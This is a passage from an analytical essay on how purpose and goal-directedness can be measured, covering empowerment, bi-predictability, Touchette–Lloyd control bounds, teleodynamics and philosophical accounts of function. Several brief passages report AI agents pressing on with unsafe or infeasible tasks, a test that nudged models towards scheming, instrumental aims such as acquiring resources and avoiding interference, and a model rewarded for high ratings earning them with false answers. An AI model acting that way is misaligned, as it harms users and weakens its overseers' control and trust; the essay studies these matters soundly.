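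Deb and Krishnan conclude that these models fail at acting more than at perceiving, but that doesn't separate willingness from ability. A model that knows a port is blocked may still be unable to work out how much to order. The maximum score is the same for every model, regardless of ability. The program also has the true probabilities behind the simulation, while the models have only a rough description of them. To apply Everitt's method, an investigator would have to tell each model which problems were present and see whether it could then work out a good order.

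Lack of skill is a less plausible explanation when a model misses a simple step. *From Knowing to Acting* (June 2026) used tasks that always require an outside tool. It counted how often a model correctly judged that it needed the tool but failed to call it properly, then subtracted how often the reverse happened. The difference was 42.58 percentage points for the standard version of the Chinese model Qwen3-235B and 1.96 for the version that reasons first. The two versions were trained differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of effort.

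A model can also be too willing. *Just Do It!?* (October 2025) tested agents that operate a computer and found that they pressed on with tasks regardless of safety or feasibility in 80.8 per cent of cases on average. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate, 63.3 per cent. The small model Qwen2.5-7B seldom did much damage, but only because it completed just 21.1 per cent of the undesirable actions, which the paper attributes to limited capability. Counting only harmful outcomes would have made its incompetence look like restraint. The statistical model in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (October 2026) allows for both too little and too much of a tendency, such as risk aversion, by giving each task a lower and an upper limit for it.

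### Goals that nobody assigned

Everitt's score concerns only the goal in the prompt. A low score could mean that the model is pursuing something else. For example, developers may train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and either aim conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. The model may then build a worse tower to save time. A high score does not rule out other goals either, because a model might do its assigned task well as a means to another end.

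The model's attraction to the useless key is the closest thing in these experiments to a goal nobody assigned. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games. They found the attraction by putting a key on the grid and counting how often the model picked it up, so the test would have missed an attraction to anything they had not thought to include. It is also unclear whether the key is a goal or just a distraction. To test this, an experimenter could block the direct route to the key and see whether the model finds another, or tell the model that picking up the key would end the run in failure and see whether it leaves the key alone.

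*Instrumental Choices* (May 2026) uses seven tasks to look for behaviours that would serve many different goals, under both ordinary conditions and controlled pressure. It classes an earlier test, which strongly nudged models towards scheming, as evidence of what models can do, not what they tend to do. Even without nudging, a test that finds none of the behaviours it looks for is evidence only about those behaviours in similar settings.

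Researchers who read a model's internal activity still have to guess what to look for, because they must choose what the probe decodes. Rajcic and Søgaard add that a goal may not be wholly inside the system. They imagine a mouse that has learned to find cheese in a maze but is aware only of searching for something yellow. A perfect reading of its brain would show that it is looking for something yellow, while its record of success would suggest that its goal is cheese. Putting a yellow sponge in the maze would show whether the mouse follows the colour or the cheese, but not which to call its goal.

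## Can purpose be a statistical property of a whole system?

A goal that is not wholly inside a system might belong to the system and its surroundings together, or to a large group whose members do not share it. People usually compare such a goal to the temperature of a gas, but those who call purpose a statistical property of a whole can mean quite different things.

Calling purpose a statistical property may mean that it is a statistic over many paths. A bias towards the attractant is almost impossible to detect in one half-second move by a bacterium, but it is clear across the 26,303 moves in one band of Lee and McShea's channel. This overall bias need not describe any individual cell. If 4.6 per cent of the cells always moved up the gradient and the rest moved at random, 52.3 per cent of all moves would still be up the gradient.

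People who call purpose a statistical property may instead mean a feature of the joint distribution of a system and its surroundings, which gives the probability of every combination of what the system observes, what it does and what happens next. For example, the link between a ship's noise and a torpedo's rudder is a property of the torpedo and the sea together. This approach might remove the need for a candidate goal, since an investigator can calculate how two things depend on each other before deciding what either is for.

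The claim can also refer to a pattern that many purposeful parts produce together, such as the way lunchtime customers spread out among the cafés on a street. Although each customer wants lunch, it is not obvious that the crowd has a purpose of its own.

### How much an action can change

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a quantity called empowerment, which measures how much a system's actions can influence what it will later observe. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, gives the formula as

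empowerment = max *I*(*A*ⁿ; *S*ₜ₊ₙ),

where *A*ⁿ is a sequence of *n* actions, *S*ₜ₊ₙ is what the system's sensors register afterwards and *I* is mutual information. The maximum runs over every possible way of distributing probability among the action sequences.

When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different end states the agent can reach. A mouse on an open floor that can step in four directions can reach four squares in one move, so its empowerment is 2 bits. With two moves it has 16 possible sequences but can reach only nine different squares, so its empowerment is 3.17 bits. In a corner, two of the four moves run into a wall, so the mouse can reach only three squares in one move, including the one it is on, and its empowerment is 1.58 bits. Unreliable actions also lower empowerment. The mouse on the icy floor, which chose between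 left and right but slipped the wrong way a quarter of the time, had an empowerment of 0.19 bits instead of the 1 bit it would have had without slipping.

Taking the maximum removes the mouse's actual behaviour from the calculation. Mice on the same square have the same empowerment whether they run to the cheese, flee from it or fall asleep. Empowerment therefore measures the opportunities available to a system, whether or not the system uses them.

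A designer can turn empowerment into a goal by building a system that seeks situations where its empowerment is high. Kapelko combines empowerment with curiosity in a definition of agency, and suggests that aims which help with almost any goal, such as acquiring resources and avoiding interference, are ways of raising empowerment. Kapelko bases this suggestion on a short list of such aims, not on an experiment. A system built to seek empowerment still has a goal that somebody chose for it, which is to keep its options open.

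### A memory outscores a regulator

A measure called bi-predictability uses what the system actually does. Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, define it as

*P* = MI(*S*,*A*;*S*′)/(*H*(*S*) + *H*(*A*) + *H*(*S*′)),

where *S* is the state the system observes, *A* is its action, *S*′ is the state that follows, MI is mutual information and *H* is entropy. A passive system takes no actions, so for it *H*(*A*) is zero.

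*P* cannot exceed 1/2. The mutual information cannot be larger than either the uncertainty in *S*′ or the combined uncertainty in *S* and *A*. These two uncertainties add up to at most the denominator, so the smaller is at most half of it. *P* reaches 1/2 only if the state and action completely determine the outcome and the outcome completely reveals the state and action.

The coin-turning machine described earlier provides a test. Let *S* be the face on which a fair coin lands, *A* the machine's action (turning the coin or leaving it), and *S*′ the face showing afterwards. When the machine is unplugged, the coin is a passive memory that keeps its one bit.

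| Machine | *H*(*S*) | *H*(*A*) | *H*(*S*′) | Mutual information | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplugged | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Turns the coin at random | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Leaves heads showing nine times in ten | 1 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.19 |
| Always leaves heads showing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always leaves tails showing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The better a machine controls the coin, the lower its *P*. A perfect regulator cancels every disturbance, so the final face does not reveal how the coin landed, and the mutual information between the two is zero. Recording *S*′ after the next toss would not help, because the new face does not depend on the old one.

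Hafez and colleagues offer *P* as a measure of coupling, not purpose, so these scores do not refute them. Their definition of agency is harder to defend. They propose that a system is an agent if the state does not fully determine its action, if the action changes what happens beyond what the state already predicts, and if predicting forwards and inferring backwards leave different amounts of uncertainty. The machine that turns the coin at random meets all three conditions, while the perfect regulator fails two because the face of the coin determines its action.

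The same definition explains why agents cannot reach the ceiling of 1/2, which the paper presents as a drawback of autonomy. The definition requires the two kinds of uncertainty to differ, but both are zero at the ceiling, so any system that reaches it is excluded. For example, a device that records both an incoming bit and the result of its own coin toss scores exactly 1/2 and is therefore excluded, even though its actions are free and have effects.

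In 600 simulations of a double pendulum, a rod swinging from the end of another rod, *P* averaged about 0.47. A simulated running robot with a trained policy scored 0.33, the same as the random coin-turner. The pendulum probably scored high largely because Hafez and colleagues sampled its state 1,000 times a second and sorted the readings into coarse bins, so consecutive readings usually fell into the same bin. Anything that changes slowly compared with the sampling rate would score well.

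*P* may be more useful as an alarm. The researchers disturbed the robot, for example by altering gravity or adding noise to its sensors. An alarm based on *P* and three related quantities detected 89 per cent of the disturbances, against 44 per cent for one based on the robot's reward. An alarm with four signals has more chances to go off than an alarm with one, but *P* alone also detected disturbances faster than reward did, with a median delay of 74 time windows against 184. In conversations between language models, *P* correlated with the structural similarity of the texts in 29 of 34 conditions, but with a judge's ratings of their quality in only 15. *P* evidently reflects how closely the two sides of a conversation are connected, whether or not the conversation is going well.

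### What control takes away

Older work on control measures how much uncertainty about the outcome a regulator removes. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), W. Ross Ashby stated the law of requisite variety, according to which a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. Suppose there are eight equally likely disturbances, and each leads to a different outcome under any single response. A regulator with two responses can then reduce the eight outcomes to four at best. Its two responses amount to 1 bit of variety, so it can remove at most 1 of the disturbances' 3 bits, leaving at least 2.

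Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd separated the part of this reduction that depends on information in a paper of 2000. Their bound is

*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S*′) ≤ (largest reduction possible without observing *S*) + *I*(*S*;*A*).

A machine that ignores the coin's face can't reduce the uncertainty, because turning over a fair coin leaves heads and tails equally likely. The first term on the right is therefore zero. The machine that leaves heads showing nine times in ten has 0.531 bits of mutual information between face and action, and it lowers the uncertainty by the same amount, from 1 bit to 0.469. The perfect regulator has 1 bit of mutual information and removes 1 bit of uncertainty, while both figures are zero for the unplugged and random machines. This ranking reverses the one *P* gives and agrees with what most people would say about which machine is in control.

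The bound may also give a reason to treat the ball in the bowl differently from a torpedo. The bowl greatly reduces the uncertainty about where the ball will be, but nothing in it has to register where the ball was, so the entire reduction belongs to the first term, provided the observer does not count the push of the slope as an action. The torpedo can reach a ship in an unknown position only by using information about where the ship is.

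But the machine that always leaves tails showing also removes 1 bit. Similarly, a thermostat set to 20 degrees and one set to 15 may remove equal amounts of uncertainty about the temperature. The bound limits what any regulator can achieve, whatever its goal.

### Flipping one bit

Mutual information between two things does not show that either affects the other. Two thermometers in the same garden agree because both respond to the weather. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil, 2026) therefore measures information by intervening. It simulates a system twice from the same starting state, flips one cell's bit in one of the runs, and compares the results. In a deterministic system, if a fair coin decides whether to flip the bit, the mutual information between the flip and any other cell is 1 bit when the flip changes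 that cell and 0 when it does not.

Averaging these results gives a profile with three main scores, each between 0 and 1. The first covers changes that start inside the supposed agent and reach its surroundings, and the second covers changes that pass from the surroundings into the agent. The third covers retention, meaning changes inside the agent that last even when the experimenter holds the surroundings to their original course.

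LuValle and colleagues tried this on cellular automata similar to the Game of Life, but with 210 cells in a ring instead of a grid. They treated ten cells as the agent and gave them one rule, and gave the rest another. Among 2,000 pairs of rules, outward influence was stronger in 725 and inward influence in 900, while 375 had a combined score of zero. The average combined score was 0.023. When every cell followed the same simple rule, switching on if exactly one of its two neighbours was on, the score was 0.123, although the cells had no task to perform. Conversely, an agent that repairs damage scores low on retention because it erases the flipped bit. LuValle and colleagues acknowledge that this low score is not evidence against its agency.

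They can connect information to success only by specifying a task. A regulator faces an unpredictable challenge with two possible values, and its response must match. No fixed response does better than guessing. Information passes from the challenge to a sensor, then to an action, then to the response, with no other route. They prove that if the regulator's error rate *ε* is below one half, each link must carry at least 1 − *h*(*ε*) bits, where *h*(*ε*) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *ε*. Information cannot increase along the chain, so every link must carry at least as much as arrives at the end. A regulator that succeeds 78.8 per cent of the time needs at least 0.25 bits at every link.

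However, information at every link does not guarantee success. In one simulation, the three links made errors 10, 5 and 10 per cent of the time, and the controller succeeded in 78.8 per cent of trials. A second controller, identical except that it reversed every action, succeeded in 21.2 per cent. Both had the same information at each link, so an investigator who had only the profile could not tell the working controller from the harmful one.

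The investigator also has to draw the system boundary. With one pair of rules, enlarging the agent from 6 to 20 cells shifted the balance of influence from mainly inward to mainly outward. The added cells also took on the agent's rule, so the enlargement changed the system itself as well as how it was divided.

### Looking ahead

Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, grade purpose by how far into the future a system's model reaches. They build on the free energy principle, Friston's theory that living things act to avoid surprising observations. A generative model states how likely each observation is, given the hidden causes that might produce it. The surprise of an observation *o* is −ln *P*(*o*), which is large when *o* is improbable. Systems usually cannot calculate this directly, but they can reduce a related quantity called variational free energy,

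*F* = −ln *P*(*o*) + *D*,

where *D* measures how far the system's guess about the hidden causes is from the correct inference. *D* is never negative, so *F* is never lower than the surprise, and reducing *F* puts a limit on how surprising the world can be.

Beni and Friston attribute advanced purpose only to systems that model the consequences of their own possible actions. A person who adds cold milk to her tea has this kind of purpose because she has compared what would happen with and without it. They describe her as minimising expected free energy, which is how undesirable she expects an action's outcome to be, minus the information she expects to gain from the action. For example, a cautious sip may be worth taking because it will reveal how hot the tea is. The tea itself has no advanced purpose, because it cools at a rate that depends only on the present difference between its temperature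 and the room's. On their view evolution has none either, because natural selection acts on the variants that exist now and does not compare future ones.

This grading ranks the marble, the bacterium and the person roughly as most people would. Beni and Friston call it a measure, but they sort systems into kinds without giving them numbers. An experimenter could perhaps get a number by putting cheese behind a glass wall, so that a mouse has to walk away from the cheese to reach it, and lengthening the detour until the mouse fails. Each detour would have to be new, because the mouse could follow a familiar one out of habit.

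*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) presents a related scheme with three classes: systems without memory, systems with memory but fixed rules, and systems whose rules change through their own activity. Only systems in the third class can be agents. The paper lists on/off thermostats, under two different names, as examples of both of the first two classes, so a device's class can depend on how someone describes it.

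An investigator who uses the free energy principle may still have to name a candidate goal. The principle appears to make this unnecessary, because it treats a system's typical observations as the ones it expects and acts to bring about. But a prisoner who has spent 20 years in a cell typically observes its walls, and he may want to leave. To represent this, the investigator has to write the prisoner's preference for freedom into the model, which amounts to naming his goal.

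### A crowd that settles

Purpose is an explicit assumption in statistical teleodynamics, a theory that applies the mathematics of gases to populations of agents. In *A unified theory of emergent equilibrium phenomena in active and passive matter*, Venkatasubramanian, Sivaram and Das (2022) suppose that each member of a large population chooses among several states, and that the utility of a state depends partly on how many others are in it. The population is in equilibrium when every member has the same utility, so no member can gain by switching.

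They show that this condition is equivalent to maximising a single quantity for the whole population, called the potential. A state's utility is the rate at which the potential rises as more of the population moves into it. For gas molecules they use the utility

*h* = −*E*/*kT* − ln *N*,

where *E* is the energy of the state, *N* is the number of molecules in it, *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Setting *h* equal for all the molecules gives the standard distribution of energies in a gas. Maximising the potential is then the same as minimising the gas's free energy in the sense used in thermodynamics.

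Suppose that 100 people choose between two cafés, that having *N* customers lowers a café's utility by ln *N*, and that one café is otherwise better by ln 3, or about 1.10. In equilibrium, 75 people go to the better café and 25 to the other, and everyone has the same utility. If 100 molecules can each be in either of two states whose energies differ by 1.10*kT*, on average 75 will be in the lower one, so counting how many are in each place or state would not show which population had purposes.

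The crowd also behaves as if it had a goal of its own. If a tour guide leads 20 people from the better café to the other, customers drift back until the split is 75 to 25 again, and they reach the same split from any other starting point. This tendency is a real property of the crowd, but no customer is aiming for the split, and the theory explains it by assuming what each customer wants. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues accept that molecules have no purposes. They imagine a scale from 0 per cent for molecules to 100 per cent for fully strategic people, but a population's place on this scale cannot be determined from the equilibrium.

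The same problem affects the example from economics, in which people compete for jobs. A job's utility is *α* ln *w* − *β*(ln *w*)² − *γ* ln *N*, where *w* is the salary and *N* is the number of people who earn it. The terms represent the benefit of the pay, the effort of earning it and the competition. If all jobs have equal utility, *N* follows a bell curve when plotted against the logarithm of salary. But incomes that rise and fall by random percentages each year also approach such a curve, so finding one in real data would not show that people had sought out the best jobs.

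### Molecules, limbs and hives

Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, decide whether a whole system has its own goal by looking for one that differs in scale or kind from the goals of its parts. When a salamander loses part of a leg, its cells regrow the missing amount and then stop, although a leg is far longer than any cell. Levin and Resnik list 26 characteristics of intelligence, from persistence to morality, and treat persistence and plasticity as the minimum, which a thermostat meets and a piece of granite does not.

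The café crowd and the gas would also meet that minimum. Levin and Resnik also expect an agent's parts to be well integrated, and they describe significant agents as comparing measurements with a set point. Nobody in the street compares the split with 75 to 25, whereas a salamander's regrowth depends on information about how much of the limb is missing. This comparison seems the right test for purpose, but it relies on a mechanism rather than a statistic.

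Levin and Resnik also take efficient control as a sign that an experimenter has found the right level. They cite an experiment in which 24 hours of treatment set off a year and a half of leg regrowth, with no need to direct individual cells. A large result from a small trigger is weak evidence by itself, because a detonator produces one too. The salamander's ability to adjust its regrowth to the size of the injury is better evidence.

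The network of genes and proteins inside a cell is a harder case. Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and colleagues (2025), in *AI-driven automated discovery tools reveal diverse behavioral competencies of biological networks*, simulated 30 published models of such networks. They varied the starting concentrations, recorded the concentrations at which two chosen molecules settled, and called that end point a goal. Using different pairs of molecules gave them 432 systems. A search program repeatedly picked an end point it had not yet reached and tried to find starting concentrations that led to it. On average, the program found a wider range of end points in 290 runs than random trials found in 900.

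The researchers then disturbed the networks on their way by adding noise, pushing the concentrations off course, and putting up "walls" that blocked the path the two molecules would normally have taken. Some networks ended almost exactly where they would have without the disturbance, while others were easily diverted. The walls make this a more demanding test than nudging a ball, since Kodaj distinguished the rat from the ball by how they responded to barriers. But a network may have an easier way past a wall, because while two concentrations are held up, the others can keep changing until they move the path in another direction.

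Reaching many end points also differs from plasticity, in which a system reaches the same end from many starts. These networks often reached different ends from different starts. In some cases this may be because the total amount of a protein stays fixed during a reaction, so starting with more of it leaves more at the end. Etcheverry and colleagues state that their use of "goal" does not imply purpose. They measured how stable a network's attractors are, and that stability belongs to the network as a whole because each concentration depends on the others.

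Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, would probably not count such a network as even a candidate for having goals. Their test is to imagine taking a thing out and putting it back at a random place in its normal environment, and to ask whether it could then maintain itself and reproduce.

| Thing moved | Could it maintain itself and reproduce? |
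|---|---|
| Gene | No, it depends on the cell's copying machinery |
| Retrotransposon (DNA that copies itself around the genome) | Yes within a cell, if it carries or can borrow the enzymes |
| Cell | Often, but not a long motor neuron |
| Tissue or organ | Mostly not, without a careful connection to a blood supply |
| Organism | Usually |
| Honeybee colony | Yes, and beekeepers routinely move hives |

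Bourrat and Barron call it a metonymic fallacy to credit a part with a goal that belongs only to the whole. Mistakes about which level has the goal can mislead research. Biologists once thought worker bees existed to serve the queen, and so overlooked how much the workers collectively control her. But Bourrat and Barron consider it harmless shorthand to say the heart is for pumping blood, even though a heart fails their test.

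Bourrat and Barron would disagree with Levin and Resnik about the salamander's regrowing limb, a tissue that cannot live alone but corrects its own shape. The disagreement is partly about what to count. Bourrat and Barron ask which things can keep themselves going, a question with its own literature, and consider only the goals of survival and reproduction. A mule cannot reproduce, yet it looks for food as persistently as a horse does. Their result also depends on the environment they choose, as the retrotransposon shows.

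Powers's test for the controlled variable is a more direct way to find the level at which a system pursues a particular goal. If an experimenter removes half of an ant colony's foragers and the flow of food recovers because other ants change jobs, the colony's food supply is a better candidate for the controlled variable than any property of a single ant.

### Doing without a named goal

Empowerment, bi-predictability and the information profile all describe a system together with its surroundings. An investigator can calculate them without naming a goal, so each gives the same result for the machine that keeps heads showing and the machine that keeps tails showing. They measure influence or coupling. A system needs some influence to pursue anything, but it can have a lot of it without pursuing a goal. Statistics over paths do capture direction, but only once someone has chosen the goal.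 Teleodynamics describes a true property of a population, but the purposes in it belong to the members, and the theorist assumes them.

An investigator could also infer the goal from the behaviour by looking for the state to which the system returns. Etcheverry and colleagues identify goals this way, but the method also assigns a goal to the marble in the bowl. Touchette and Lloyd's distinction could help to exclude the marble. For each outcome, an investigator would compare how often it occurs with how often it could occur if the system had no information about its surroundings. The coin shows heads every time with one machine and tails every time with the other, whereas a machine that could not see the coin would get either result only half the time. By this comparison, the two machines would have opposite goals, without anyone naming those goals beforehand, and the unplugged machine would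 have none.

The investigator would still have to choose a boundary, a list of actions and a way of describing the outcomes. If two outcomes always occurred together, the comparison could not show which was the goal. It would also identify no goal for Scheffler's knight, because he is no more likely to find the Grail by searching than by staying at home.

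## Purposes that belong to the system itself

The machine that always leaves heads showing gets its goal from whoever built it. If someone rewired it to leave tails, that would be a fault only if somebody wanted heads. A heart that stops pumping, by contrast, has gone wrong whether or not anybody cares. Philosophers disagree about what explains this difference, but most of their explanations rely on facts that a record of behaviour does not contain.

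### A tree and a watch

In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant compared living things with a watch. The wheels of a watch move one another, but no wheel makes another, and a watch cannot replace a wheel that breaks. A tree grows its own leaves, and the leaves feed the tree, so repeatedly stripping its leaves will kill it.

Kant called a thing like a tree a natural purpose and set two conditions for being one. First, its parts must exist and have their form only because of their place in the whole. Second, the parts must produce one another. A watch meets the first condition but not the second. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* quotes his summary of a natural purpose as an "organised and self-organising being".

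Kant thought people had to study organisms such as trees as if these had purposes, because he expected that nobody would ever explain even a blade of grass by mechanical laws alone. He did not conclude that organisms really have purposes. Later philosophers wanted purpose to be an ordinary natural fact. Some explained a part's purpose by how the part came to exist, and others by how it keeps existing now.

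### What earlier hearts did

Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is Z if the thing is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of its being there. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump, so pumping is the function. The definition also covers a thermostat's sensor, which is there because its designer knew it would register temperature.

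Christopher Boorse replied in 1976 with a counterexample to Wright's definition. A scientist notices that a hose is leaking chlorine, but the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The leak persists because it releases gas, so on Wright's definition releasing gas is its function.

Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) avoids this result by requiring a history of copying. Today's hearts are copies of earlier hearts, by way of genes. Earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped their owners survive and breed, and this is partly why hearts exist now. Pumping is therefore what a heart is supposed to do. The leak is not a copy of earlier leaks, so it is not supposed to do anything. A malformed heart that has never pumped is still supposed to pump, because the hearts it descends from did.

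Millikan accepts that if molecules came together by accident to form an exact double of a living person, the double's heart would pump but have no function, because it does not descend from earlier hearts. This is awkward, because a surgeon could find nothing unusual about the heart, and the double would die without it.

Training adjusts a network's weights according to how well its outputs score, so a trained AI model responds as it does because of what similar responses achieved before. That history seems to be enough to give the model a function on Wright's account. On Millikan's, whether the model has a function depends on whether repeatedly adjusting one network counts as copying and selection. Haidemariam (2026), in *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, says that accounts of this kind fit artificial systems only imperfectly, because engineers arrange the selection.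 If training does give the model a function, that function is whatever training rewarded, which may not be what the developers wanted. A model rewarded for answers that people rate highly would have the function of earning high ratings, even when a false answer earns them.

### What the body does now

Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023) argue in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality* that purpose cannot begin with selection. Selection requires more variants than can survive, and organisms must do work to produce them. Something must therefore already be maintaining and reproducing itself before selection can favour one variant over another.

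Organisational accounts start from this self-maintenance. Andreas Weber and Francisco Varela revived Kant's natural purpose in 2002 by identifying it with a network of processes that keeps producing its own parts and boundary. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, develop the idea in terms of constraints. A constraint steers a process and stays much the same while doing so, as an artery steers blood. The argument has five steps:

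1. A living thing falls apart unless it keeps doing work.
2. Constraints direct that work.
3. Constraints wear out, and each depends on others in the same system to rebuild or maintain it. This mutual dependence is called closure.
4. What the constraints do therefore helps to determine whether they continue to exist.
5. The system therefore has a standard of success, its own continued existence, that no observer has to supply.

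*A heterogenetic theory of living systems* (2026) describes closure as a fixed-point condition. Roughly, a system is closed if its working parts together produce or maintain every one of those parts. A thermostat and its heater are not closed, because they produce warm air but do not produce or maintain their own parts.

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, define a part's function as its contribution to a closed system of this kind. The heart's pumping maintains the body, which maintains the heart. The double's heart has this function from its first beat. A thermostat's sensor has no function in this sense, because the thermostat does nothing to make or repair the sensor.

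Current AI models also lack closure in Mossio and Bich's sense, because people and other machines maintain the chips they run on. Haidemariam argues that AI agents can nevertheless have "synthetic teleology", because they generate, evaluate and revise goals in a continuous loop. But this loop maintains only a set of goals, and closure would require the system to maintain whatever runs the loop as well.

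The fifth step of the argument is the hardest to defend. A critic can agree that an animal whose heart stops will cease to exist, but still deny that the animal has failed at anything, just as a candle that goes out has not failed at anything. Defenders answer that the heart's own existence depends on its pumping, so the standard for success or failure does not come from an observer. This answer explains where a standard would come from if there were one, but it does not prove that there is one.

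Critics also doubt that closure distinguishes living things from non-living ones. A candle flame helps to sustain itself by melting the wax and drawing in the air it needs. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) uses closure to separate a cell from a flame, since a flame has no set of constraints that regenerate one another. But García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, objects that autocatalysis, in which the products of a reaction speed up their own production, meets the usual criteria without being alive. He and Deacon propose a stricter criterion, which requires two self-organising processes linked so that the waste of one is an ingredient of the other and each stops the other from exhausting itself. Mossio and Bich think closure is very unlikely outside biology, but they leave open whether simpler self-organising systems determine themselves in some weaker way.

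A worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, so her sting does not maintain her. Millikan can still say that the sting has a purpose because stinging protected earlier colonies, but an organisational account has to treat the colony, rather than the bee, as the system that maintains itself.

### Habits that keep themselves going

A stamp collector does not need stamps to stay alive. To cover purposes like stamp collecting, Barandiaran and Rama extend the idea of self-maintenance from the body to behaviour. Each time someone acts on a habit, it becomes easier to repeat, which they compare to a river deepening its bed and so channelling more water along the same course. They say a single habit is more like a parasite than a self, but a person has a whole web of habits that support or disrupt one another, and an act can be good or bad for that web.

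They also object to treating goals simply as attractors. If a goal is wherever behaviour ends up, no behaviour can fail, and the main goal of every organism is to die. They therefore require behaviour to start in relation to the goal, adjust to obstacles, and end differently depending on whether it succeeded. After a failure the agent should try something else or give up, and giving up should affect what it does next, so a robot that merely records "failed" and stops does not qualify.

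Scheffler's knight qualifies if the Grail organises his search and his disappointments. Barandiaran and Rama give the example of a musician who trains for years to play in a concert hall that has been demolished. They still call the hall an attractor.

Barandiaran and Rama's main case is an error that infants make at about 8 to 12 months. An adult hides a toy in place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it in place B while the infant watches, but after a few seconds' delay, the infant reaches for A. This would count as a failure to pursue the toy if the score were based on movement towards it. But infants look at the adults more after searching in the wrong place, which suggests that they expected to find the toy there. Barandiaran and Rama attribute the error to a conflict between a recently formed habit of reaching for A and a short-term memory of B.

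A thermostat has no such web, because switching the heater on does not strengthen its tendency to do so again. The same is true of an AI model whose weights are fixed. A model that kept learning from its own actions would come closer to having one. Barandiaran and Rama also expect purposeful behaviour to show pink noise, fluctuations whose power is roughly inversely proportional to their frequency. Many electronic components produce pink noise too, so finding it would be weak evidence of purpose.

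### Getting something wrong

Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, propose that goal-directed activities are alike in that they can go right or wrong. Their main example is blood clotting. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, cannot detect an injury directly. They respond to a short repeated sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that blood normally touches only when a vessel is damaged. Hill and colleagues call the sequence a marker for injury. A fatty deposit in an artery can expose the same sequence when there is no wound, and the resulting clot may block the artery.

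Eating also depends on markers. Nutrients take hours to reach the tissues, so an animal that kept eating until they arrived would eat far too much. A stretched stomach is one of the signals that stop it earlier.

The *E. coli* in Lee and McShea's channel swam towards a chemical that they could not feed on. If that chemical is a marker for food, the cells were making a mistake. Their persistence score of about 0.04 measures how consistently they made this mistake, but it would have been the same if the chemical had been nourishing.

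The idea also helps answer an objection that Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy raised against Nagel in 1984. An immune system that attacks the body's own cells does so persistently, so a behavioural definition seems to make destroying the body its goal. Hill and colleagues reply that the goal is still to destroy infections, but the system has mistaken the body's molecules for an invader's.

In *Biological Mistakes*, Oderberg, Hill and colleagues use the capacity for mistakes to separate biology from physics, since atoms only follow physical laws. Oderberg (2025) goes further and proposes this capacity as a testable definition of life. But a thermostat also relies on a marker, the temperature at its sensor, and a warm thumb can trigger the wrong response much as a fatty deposit can trigger platelets to form a clot. The thermostat's response is a mistake only by its owner's standard, whereas the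 clot is a mistake because it endangers the body. An investigator must already know whose standard applies to tell the two cases apart, so the capacity for mistakes is more a sign of purpose than an explanation of it.

The accounts give these verdicts on the four test cases:

| Case | Selection history | Present self-maintenance | Capacity for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | Function is to pump | Function is to pump | Can beat wrongly for the body's needs |
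| Thermostat | Has a function because of its makers' choices | None of its own | Only by its owner's standard |
| Double without a history | None at first | Same as the original's | Probably the same as the original's |
| Trained AI model | What training rewarded, if training counts as selection | None of its own at present | Only by its developers' or users' standards |

The person and the double would behave identically in the same surroundings, so they would get the same persistence and MEG scores. On Millikan's account, only the person's heart has a function. The organisational account treats the person and the double alike, but it distinguishes between some other systems that behave identically. For example, a robot the size of a bacterium might copy every run and tumble of a real one. The bacterium uses food to rebuild the parts that let it swim, while an experimenter replaces the robot's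 parts and recharges it. On this account, only the bacterium has a purpose of its own. If either account is right, a behavioural score cannot show whether a purpose belongs to the system itself.

### Measuring the history or the organisation

Biologists usually have to reconstruct selection history from fossils, related species and differences in survival, but they can also watch selection happen. For example, they could breed bacteria for thousands of generations in conditions where following a chemical brings no food, and see whether the tendency to follow it fades. This would show what maintains the tendency, but not why it first spread. The history of an AI model is easier to study, because developers can record what training rewarded and train again with a different reward.

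To measure self-maintenance, an investigator has to find out which parts sustain which others. Montévil and Mossio (2015) suggest using this mutual dependence to draw the boundary between one biological system and another. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) turn the idea into a procedure, building on Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr's models of self-manufacturing systems, which make and assemble their own components.

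The investigator first specifies the proposed system, the activity to be explained and the period. They then separate lasting constraints from the faster processes they steer, and draw a graph of which constraints maintain which others. The investigator then disturbs each constraint, checking that the effect is specific, since a poison that damages everything would make every part look essential. If the system restores or replaces the constraint without outside help, the case for closure is stronger. Finally, the investigator repeats the analysis with other reasonable boundaries and timescales.

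López-Díaz and Gershenson also propose several metrics. Their semantic closure index concerns "interpreters", the parts that turn a signal into an effect, such as a receptor that changes how a cell swims. The index is

SCI = Σ *W* × internal × functional / Σ *W*,

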